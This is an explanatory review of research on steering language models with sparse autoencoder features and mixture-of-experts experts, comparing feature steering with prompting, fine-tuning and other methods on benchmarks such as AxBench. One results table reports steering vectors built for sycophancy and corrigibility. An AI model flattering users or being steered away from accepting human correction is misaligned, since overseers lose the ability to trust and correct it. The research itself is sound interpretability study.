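# How reliable is steering with sparse autoencoder features, and do sparse architectures allow better control?

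## Sparse autoencoder features, steering and mixtures of experts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a trained language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few components from a very large learned set. People can give many of the components a plain label, such as "errors in computer code". The labels suggest that someone could control the model by turning the component that matches a behaviour up or down while the model runs, leaving everything else alone. Changing a model's internals during use, without retraining it, is called steering. In practice, this method often changes the behaviour only weakly or also damages abilities it was not meant to affect. A separate line of work studies models built from many parts from the start, especially mixtures of experts,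 where the parts themselves might serve as the controls.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each token from those before it. For every token it keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which the field calls the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update back. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one layer as

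r(next) = r + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at each token on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models compute what they compute, unroll this sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Steering depends on this additive layout. A researcher can add a vector of her own between two layers, and the later layers process the result as they would any other residual stream.

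In large language models, a neuron (a single number inside a layer) rarely seems to stand for just one thing, which makes individual neurons a poor basis for choosing a steering vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Turning up the polysemantic neuron to get more talk of cities would presumably also produce more dates and code.

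The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with tiny networks that were given five artificial quantities but only two dimensions to store them in. Only two directions can be perpendicular in two dimensions, so storing more quantities requires overlap. When the quantities were sparse (each was absent most of the time), the networks stored more than two.

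When five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and so partly overlap. If one concept is present at strength 1, a detector that points along a neighbouring direction reads cos 72°, about 0.31, although its own concept is absent. A small threshold removes that false reading. If the concepts on both sides are present at once, the reading doubles to 0.62, and a threshold high enough to block it would also miss many real but weak cases. So the arrangement works as long as concepts seldom coincide. The overlap also affects steering, because pushing 10 units along one direction makes the detectors on either side read 3.1.

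Barez and colleagues caution in their survey that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every concept. A second underlying assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction, so adding more of the direction adds more of the concept. They find support for a weak version that covers some concepts, but substantial evidence against a version that covers all of them.

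### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train the SAE after the language model is finished, and they keep the model fixed. They run the model over a large body of text and record the residual stream at one layer, which gives them a very large collection of vectors h. The SAE learns to turn each h into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to rebuild h from that list.

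The encoder produces that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic, each feature i has a weight vector wᵢ and an offset aᵢ, and its activation is

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + aᵢ)

The product wᵢ·h measures how far h points along wᵢ, and the maximum sets all negative results to zero. The whole list z is the sparse code. The decoder turns the code back into a vector of the original size:

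ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the sum does not reproduce. Each feature therefore has a rule for when it is active (wᵢ and aᵢ) and a direction that it writes (dᵢ), and training does not force wᵢ and dᵢ to point the same way.

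The training loss, averaged over the recorded vectors, is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalizes inaccuracy, the second penalizes activation, and λ sets their relative weight. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could lower it by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the code any sparser.

In a small example, the residual stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). b is zero, λ is 0.1 and the recorded vector is h = (3.2, 1.5). The code (3.2, 1.5, 0) rebuilds h exactly, and its loss is 0.1 × 4.7 = 0.47. The code (2, 0, 2) gives ĥ = (3.2, 1.6), which is off by 0.1 in the second number, but its loss is lower, at 0.01 + 0.40 = 0.41. Using d₃ alone would be sparser, but even its best value, 3.12, leaves a squared error of about 2.76,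 far more than the reduction in the penalty.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

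Newer designs mostly change the encoder, because the penalty in the loss above also shrinks the activations of features that are present. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. The decoder still computes a weighted sum of directions, so the steering formulas still apply.

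Because there can be millions of features, another language model usually labels them. It reads passages on which a feature is active, writes a description, and uses that description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The description is scored on how accurate the predictions are. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a label is based only on when the feature is active, not on how changing the feature affects the output. The word "feature" can hide this gap. Barez and colleagues use it for any structure in a model's activations that both tracks and influences a concept, whereas Ronge and colleagues use it only for a unit of the SAE. Under the narrower definition, whether a feature matches the concept on its label is an open question for each feature.

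### Two ways to steer with a feature

The simpler intervention adds a direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering strength. In the toy example, adding d₃ with α = 5 moves h from (3.2, 1.5) to (6.2, 5.5). The displacement is the same wherever the researcher applies the change, whether or not the feature was already active. The direction d doesn't have to come from an SAE. For comparison, Templeton and colleagues also built steering vectors from a few examples by subtracting the model's average activity on texts that don't show a concept from its average activity on texts that do.

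Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value c instead, whatever the input. The procedure in *Scaling Monosemanticity* splits h into the reconstruction ĥ and the error e, replaces zᵢ with c inside the reconstruction, and then adds e back unchanged. The terms for all other features stay as they were, so the whole operation reduces to

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the example, z₃ is 2. Clamping feature 3 to 5 adds 3d₃, so h becomes (5.0, 3.9). Clamping it to 0 subtracts 2d₃ and leaves (2.0, −0.1), the sum of feature 1's contribution and the error. If the researcher passed on the edited reconstruction without the error, the first result would be (5.0, 4.0). The difference is small here, but in a real model, dropping the error can damage the output even without steering.

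With clamping, the displacement at each token depends on how active the feature already was. Clamping feature 3 at 5 adds 5d₃ where the feature was inactive, the same as addition with α = 5. It changes nothing where the feature was already at 5, and it subtracts 3d₃ where the feature was at 8. A clamp meant to strengthen a feature can therefore weaken it at the tokens where it was strongest.

Researchers usually quote the clamp value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text. If that maximum is 4, a clamp "at 10×" means c = 40. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10× and 10×, and applied the clamp at every token position. The encoder never produces negative values, but a clamp can use one, which adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction. They found that interesting effects typically required values outside the range the feature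 reaches by itself. They guessed that this is because related features normally become active together, while the experiment changes only one. At extremes such as ±100×, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating a single token endlessly.

One sparse autoencoder feature became active on many kinds of programming error. When researchers clamped it to 3× on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to −5× on a program with a misspelled variable name, the model printed the result the program would have given without the mistake. The researchers had found and labelled the feature by looking only at when it was active, so effects like these make features attractive as controls.

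Feature steering became widely known in May 2024 through Anthropic's public demonstration *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). The company turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and put the altered model online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. By Anthropic's own account, it mentioned the bridge in most answers, even when the bridge was irrelevant. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that steering can strongly change a model's behavior, but rather poor evidence that it can do so selectively.

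### Mixtures of experts

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, the feed-forward part of a layer is a single network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has N separate networks in its place, the experts, together with a router. For the vector x at a given token, the router computes a score for each expert. The layer keeps only the few experts with the highest scores, converts their scores into weights gᵢ, and outputs

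y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The weight of every expert outside the selection is zero, and the model skips the computation for it. The sum y then joins the residual stream like any other update.

Herbst and colleagues define routing sparsity as the share of experts that a layer uses per token, so a smaller number means sparser routing. The share is 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models they studied, and about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Developers adopted mixtures of experts because they perform like a large model while using only as much computation as a smaller one. Easier control would be a by-product, and the argument for it is that built-in sparsity makes a network less likely to represent unrelated concepts in the same place.

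The natural intervention on such a model is to switch an expert off, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose the router picks experts 1 and 2 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The layer then adds (7, 3) to the residual stream. If a researcher sets expert 1's weight to zero after the selection, the layer adds (0, 3). She could instead exclude expert 1 before the selection, so that the router picks the next-ranked expert in its place. If that is expert 3, with output (−5, 5), and the new weights are 0.6 for expert 2 and 0.4 for expert 3, the layer adds (−2, 8). The description "we switched off expert 1" would fit both interventions, even though their results differ.

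Adding a vector inserts the same content at each token where it is applied, whereas switching off an expert removes its contribution, gᵢEᵢ(x), which depends on the token. If the router would not have chosen that expert, the layer's output for that input does not change. An expert also cannot be more than off, while the steering coefficient α can grow until the model produces nonsense. However, switching off experts gives only coarse control. A layer may have on the order of a hundred experts, while an SAE has millions of features, so each expert probably has more functions than its label suggests. For finer adjustments, researchers can raise or lower the router's scores or weights without removing any experts.

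### Four tests of reliable control

People can mean quite different things when they report that steering "works". Ronge and colleagues start from Freiesleben's two-part standard, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept occurs in the input and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. Barez and colleagues give more demanding criteria in their survey: removing a feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating that feature alone should be enough to produce the behaviour, and the effect should match the feature's label without bringing in other concepts.

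These are standards for having understood a component. Control asks for something more, and the same survey notes that even a mechanism which researchers have located and causally confirmed does not automatically let them control the behaviour reliably. Four tests cover what a user of the control would want to know, and they apply to an SAE feature, an expert and a router alike:

1. The intended effect occurs.
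2. Unrelated behaviour stays intact.
3. The effect grows smoothly with steering strength.
4. Researchers can predict the result before they try it.

A striking transcript is relevant only to the first test, and only for the prompt that somebody chose to show. A proper check has to compare the steered model with the unsteered one over many ordinary prompts. For the second test, researchers have to measure things the steering was not meant to change, such as general knowledge or fluency. Steering too weak to have any effect passes this test easily, so a result on side effects means little without the size of the intended effect.

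The third test requires more than one setting. If the behaviour stays flat as α rises and the output then suddenly turns to gibberish, the control has no usable middle range, however impressive the best single output looks. An expert that is either on or off has no strength to vary, so for experts the test uses graded changes to their weights or varies the number of experts that a researcher switches off.

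The fourth and most demanding test is prediction. It requires choosing the feature, layer and strength in advance, from the label or some measurement, and getting roughly the expected behaviour on prompts not used to make that choice. Trying twenty strengths on every new prompt and picking the best answer by eye fails this test, because the search has to be repeated each time. Templeton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the strength needed for an interesting effect varies from feature to feature. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic feature steering on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and found the outcome sensitive to the layer and context as well as the strength. They argue that the field should prioritise reliable prediction and control of the output over making internal representations interpretable.

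## How feature steering compares with prompting and other methods

Someone who wants a model to talk more about baseball can ask it to, so steering with a feature is only worthwhile if it does something that prompting doesn't. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of finding a steering direction. Averaged over two models, SAE features scored about 0.17 out of 2 for steering, and prompting scored 0.89. A reply from May 2026 raised the SAE score considerably by selecting and labelling the features differently, but prompting still scored higher.

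Earlier evidence on a narrower task was more favorable to SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) found that SAE features worked about as well as directions built with labelled data. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". But this task has a fixed template and one correct name, and it doesn't require the model to write a good paragraph while being steered.

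### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and intervened at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the machine-written feature labels that the website Neuronpedia hosts for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. They tested the SAE on each concept using the feature that carried its label, so every concept had a feature supposedly devoted to it. This favours the SAE if the labels are right and handicaps it if they are wrong.

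The competing methods learned from example texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without each concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations for one group of texts from those for the other, as Templeton and colleagues had also done. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart, and its weights serve as the direction. The benchmark also introduced ReFT-r1, which adds a single direction to the residual stream during training and adjusts it until the model reproduces responses that contain the concept.

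The comparison also included three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, LoRA trains small additions to them, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the residual stream. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept in its answers, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

The detection task measures whether a method can identify texts that contain the concept. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

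In the steering task, the model answers ordinary requests from a public set called Alpaca-Eval while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried a range of strengths, picked the best one on five requests and reported the score on five others.

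| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | – |

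*Average scores in AxBench (Wu and colleagues)*

The steering scores are easier to interpret as shares of minimally acceptable answers. An answer scores between 1 and 2 if it gets at least one point on every scale, and 0 otherwise. The SAE's unrounded average of 0.165 therefore means that between 8% and 17% of its answers got at least one point on all three scales. Prompting averaged about 1.07 on the 9B model, so at least 54% of its answers met that standard.

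Much of the SAE's poor detection result came from its feature labels. When the researchers instead chose the feature that best separated the example texts, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The SAE evidently contained good detectors for most of these concepts, but the published labels often didn't identify them. Counting words did nearly as well, though, so doing well on this task doesn't require much insight into the model.

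The better detectors were no better at steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The gap was starker for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method will steer well. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task.

ReFT-r1 intervenes in the same place as the SAE and also adds one direction, but it scored more than three times as high. Adding one direction to the residual stream can therefore steer these models moderately well, so the limits of that method don't explain the SAE's weak score. ReFT-r1 did have an advantage, because its training optimised the direction for steering towards each concept, while the SAE learned its whole dictionary without concept labels. Difference-in-means also used labelled examples but wasn't trained for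 steering, and it beat the SAE by a much smaller margin.

### The reply of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench tested badly labelled features. They kept its scoring but replaced its labels and its method of choosing features. Their labels are tags, such as "baseball" or "alcohol", that users attach to their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The tags come from eleven of the site's forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

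For every feature, they computed the share of words (strictly, tokens) in a post on which the feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature "predicts" the tag. They then compared these predictions with the real tags, using

match = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts the posts that the feature correctly flags, FP those it flags without the tag, and FN the tagged posts it misses. With w = 1 this is the standard F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set w so that it depends on how common the tag is, and for a tag on 1% of posts their setting makes w about 10.

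Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 carry the tag "baseball". Feature A flags 60 posts, 55 of them correctly, and feature B flags 110, 85 of them correctly. B has the higher F1 score, at 0.81 against 0.69. With w = 10, A scores higher, at about 0.54 against 0.39. This weighting gives higher scores to features that are active on little besides the topic, even if they miss many posts about it. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their method depended heavily on this choice. They explain that users often leave out tags for topics a post only touches on, so it helps to concentrate on posts where the topic dominates.

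The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with little measured effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum. They then clamped each feature on every token while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 requests at each of 20 strengths. They tuned the procedure at one layer on seven forums and reserved four other forums and a second layer for an independent check.

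Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores but don't tabulate them. On several forums, their selected features score about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers of the 9B model). That is three to four times what SAE features scored in AxBench (0.191 and 0.140), well above difference-in-means (0.322 and 0.158), and roughly level with ReFT-r1 at its better layer (0.630). LoReFT (0.777 and 0.764) and prompting still score higher.

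However, only the comparison with prompting uses the same tags for both methods. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than many machine-written labels. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, so the evidence doesn't yet establish that SAEs match it.

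Still, easier words can't explain the whole gain. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got results close to AxBench's. The features their method selected did better than the random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels. So some features are much better controls than others, and the new procedure finds them. Dropping the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference, and the sparsity of the SAE mattered little.

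They also describe AxBench as using one strength throughout and present their separate strength for each feature as a departure, but Wu and colleagues had chosen the strength for each concept. Separate strengths therefore can't by themselves account for the improvement, though the reply did use more requests to choose them.

A more serious limit is that the procedure starts from the features already in the SAE. It searches about 131,000 of them and keeps the 50 pairs that fit best. A developer normally starts with one behaviour she wants to change, and may find no suitable feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, but report that they could not steer it well with its public SAEs.

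### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained these models to follow instructions. The AxBench scores support this premise: prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE steering scored about 0.16 and 0.17. LoReFT matched prompting on the 2B model. Two model sizes from one family are limited evidence of a trend, but if the pattern holds, the gap will be wider in today's far more capable models.

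Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A user who wants an answer that mentions baseball has no reason to care where the model got the ability to give one, so prompting is the obvious baseline, and an SAE that loses to it is the worse tool for her. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product, and see its main value in research.

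Prompting is a poor baseline for testing whether an SAE has found the directions that the model itself uses, because a good prompt draws on everything the model learned about following requests. Its success is therefore little evidence about any single direction. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 are closer comparisons, since they also supply one vector for the residual stream. Both beat the SAE in the original result, so the SAE still loses when prompting is excluded. The argument that prompting is an unfair comparison therefore helps the 2026 results, which used selected features, much more than the 2025 results, which used randomly drawn ones.

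Jørgensen and Hansen found that the selected features came close to prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must lie in the ratings for fluency and following the request. With the "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept, none for following the instruction and zero overall. A prompted model can treat the concept as one part of its task and include it where it fits, whereas clamping a feature affects every token regardless of the question.

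AxBench also sets a task that suits prompting, namely adding a harmless topic to an answer. Prompting might have less of an advantage when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions, or when a developer wants to remove a concept the model would otherwise bring up. These cases are plausible reasons to keep working on internal controls, but neither the benchmark nor the reply tests them, so they aren't evidence that SAE features would do better there.

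### Cleaning up another steering vector

An SAE can also improve a steering vector computed by another method. Difference-in-means compares example texts that differ in many ways besides the concept. If the positive examples happen to be longer or more formal, the vector picks up length and formality too. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SDCV, a method that uses the SAE to estimate which parts of the difference reflect the concept.

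Zhao and colleagues collect texts with and without the concept, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and run the SAE's encoder on it. They score each feature by dividing the difference between its average activations on the two groups by its variance within the groups, so features that separate the groups cleanly score high. They then multiply the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode the result and add the reconstruction error back. Finally, they compute a steering vector from the resulting activations by difference-in-means or with a linear probe.

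For difference-in-means, the algebra is short. The original vector v is the sum of a part S, which the selected features contribute, and a remainder R, which comes from all the other features and the reconstruction error. The new vector is

v′ = m·S + R

So SDCV reduces noise only in relative terms, by enlarging the selected part (S) while the remainder (R) stays the same length. If S has length 1 and R has length 3, setting m = 10 changes the ratio of S to R from 1 to 3 into 10 to 3. When the vector is later scaled to a usable strength, R makes up a smaller share of it.

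Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the answers. Their success rate is the share of answers that show the behaviour with steering minus the share that show it without.

| Concept | Llama, difference-in-means | Llama, probe | Gemma, difference-in-means | Gemma, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 → 24 | 10 → 22 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Corrigibility | 28 → 30 | 6 → 20 | 6 → 8 | 2 → 6 |
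| Short-term reward | 12 → 18 | 14 → 18 | 10 → 14 | 10 → 24 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 → 44 | 18 → 22 | 12 → 12 | 6 → 8 |
| Political speech | 20 → 36 | 12 → 22 | 16 → 16 | 16 → 16 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 → 2 | −2 → 8 | 10 → 8 | 6 → 8 |

*Success rates in percentage points, without and with SDCV (Zhao and colleagues)*

They summarise the gains on Llama 3.1 8B as 4 to 16 points, but their results include a gain of only 2 points, for corrigibility (willingness to let humans modify the model) with difference-in-means. The average gain on Llama is about 7 points for difference-in-means and 9 for the probe. On Gemma 2 2B, the averages are about 1 and 4 points. With 50 prompts, each answer is worth 2 points.

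Some of the gains are small because the models often gave the target response without steering. Llama gave the corrigible answer to 34 of the 50 questions without steering, so no method could add more than 32 percentage points. Difference-in-means raised the count to 48 and SDCV to 49. Gemma produced left-leaning text, the target for political speech, on 42 of 50 prompts without steering, and all four methods raised that to 50. Those results don't show which vector is better. The jump on Llama from 40 to 48 answers for political speech is more informative.

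The larger gains also call for some caution. On Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of k and five of m, which makes 35 combinations, and they also had to set the steering strength, as the plain methods do. For each concept, they describe one set of texts for building the vector and one for testing it, but no third set for choosing among the combinations. If they chose using the test prompts, SDCV had many more chances than the plain methods to get a lucky result. Another experiment gives their explanation some support, because amplifying features outside the selected group usually lowered the success rate.

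SDCV thus provides modest support for using SAEs, but for a less demanding task than steering with single features. The examples select the features, so users don't have to trust the labels. The concept also doesn't have to be represented by one feature, since k ranged from 50 to 50,000. But the method loses much of the appeal of a single, readable control.

### Differences behind the averages

An average of 0.165 could mean that all the features steer badly, or that a few steer well and many do nothing. Jørgensen and Hansen improved their results by selecting features, which suggests that the good ones are a minority. Their results also vary from forum to forum, and in the SDCV experiment the same method on the same model gained 16 points on one concept and 2 on another. A user who needs to steer one particular concept can't rely on either average.

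The scores also depend on a language model's judgment. In the reply's examples, a "cavalry" feature led the model to rewrite "The chicken is ready to eat" with a horse in it, and the judge gave zero points for the concept. A "Spain" feature produced a code comment in Spanish and also got zero. The judge can also be too generous. When asked to name a video channel about applying to graduate school, the model steered with a "dinosaur" feature suggested names like "Jurassic Jigs" and received full marks for following the instruction.

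Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish students rate answers. The students tended to be more lenient than the AI judge on some scales. The judge showed no clear sign of favouring one steering method over another, but the group was too small to rule this out. In AxBench and the reply, the researchers also use the judge's ratings to choose the steering strength, so its mistakes can affect the answers as well as their scores.

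The averages leave out the extra answers needed to find a good strength. In the reply, testing 20 strengths on 20 requests takes 400 answers for every feature, while prompting needs 20. Testing the chosen strength on other requests does show that it works beyond the ones used to find it, which is part of the prediction test. But the search has to be repeated for each new feature. Zhao and colleagues found no simple rule for their settings either, as each value of k had its own best m.

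A score at the best strength also doesn't measure how wide the usable range is. Two features can get the same score even if one works across half the strengths tried and the other works at only one.

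## Why a feature that detects a concept may not control it

In AxBench, the features that best detected a concept steered no better than those chosen by label. A feature detects a concept if its activation is high on texts that contain the concept and low on others, which depends on the encoder and the earlier layers that produce h. It controls the concept if changing the feature makes the output contain more or less of it, which depends on the decoder direction and what the later layers do with it. A label is based only on when the feature is active, so it is evidence about detection, not control.

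Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and both are 3 in texts about baseball and 0 in all others. A feature that reads and writes only the first number, with w = d = (1, 0), detects baseball perfectly. But if the later layers compute the probability of baseball words from the second number alone, adding 5d on other texts changes (0, 0) to (5, 0) without changing the output. In another model, whose later layers use the first number instead, the same addition would have a large effect. The two numbers always match on ordinary texts, so a researcher can't tell the models apart just by observing their activations and outputs on those texts.

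She can find out by looking inside the later layers. For a small steering strength α,

change in output ≈ α(d·g)

where g, the gradient, lists how fast the output changes as each number in h changes. In the example, the first entry of g is zero, so d·g is zero too. The label describes when w·h is large, while steering depends on d·g.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. No statistic computed from the activations and outputs in a dataset can determine the size, or even the sign, of a steering vector's effect unless the vector is a combination of differences between those activations. In their experiments, nearly all of the typical steering vector lay outside the span of these differences. This was almost inevitable because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, while the activations had thousands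 of dimensions.

They also removed one feature at a time in four model-SAE pairs and checked whether the correct answer became more or less likely. Predictions of the direction of this change were right in 91–97% of cases when based on the gradient, and in 17–35% when based on a linear probe. The probe may have done worse than guessing because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

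In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first in an activation-based search barely changed that probability. Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the residual stream only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so the sign predictions are better evidence.

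### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores to measure this distinction. Both start from a list of 20 tokens for each feature, obtained with the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step directly to the feature's decoder direction, skipping the layers in between, and ranks the tokens that the direction would make more likely.

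The input score measures whether the feature is active on the same words. For each of 20 to 100 sentences, the researchers take the token where the feature is most active. The score is the share of these tokens on the list.

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

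(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the value without steering. Since the vocabulary is very large, the first factor is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best token on the list.

A feature in layer 8 whose list consists of variants of "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no recognisable effect on the topic. At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature influenced the output by representing the current word, which later layers used to predict the next one. A feature in layer 22 whose list consists of variants of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write fluently about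 a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that go with the listed ones. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

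About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to about 1, while removing the same number at random didn't help. The filter also helped within later layers alone, so it does more than select features from the right layers. But this test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes the listed tokens.

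AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge rates whole answers. Filtering with a threshold of 0.1 raised the average score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer, a gain of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, a gain of 21%. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published, not with their own unfiltered runs.

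AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts whose feature passed, while the published scores for competing methods cover every concept. The new averages are close to those of some supervised methods. But like the results for the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected, they don't show that an SAE would do as well on a concept the user chooses.

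### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether SAEs with more readable features also steer better, as they should if readable features are better controls. They used three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

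They measured an SAE's interpretability by how often automatic descriptions of its features correctly predicted which new passages would activate them. For steering, the researchers applied the AxBench procedure to 100 features from each SAE. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is essentially

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse, but each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

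Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were obscuring the relation, so they introduced a way to select features, Δ Token Confidence. In the version they adopted, they take the probability p of the most likely next token and compute

Δ = −log p(with the feature amplified) + log p(without)

If amplifying a feature raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, Δ is about −0.59. If amplifying it lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1, Δ is about 1.61. The method ranks features by the absolute value of Δ, so features that raise p and features that lower it can both rank highly. It then tests groups of high-ranking features and keeps the group that steers best.

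| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

*Average steering scores out of 2, by method of selecting features (Wang and colleagues)*

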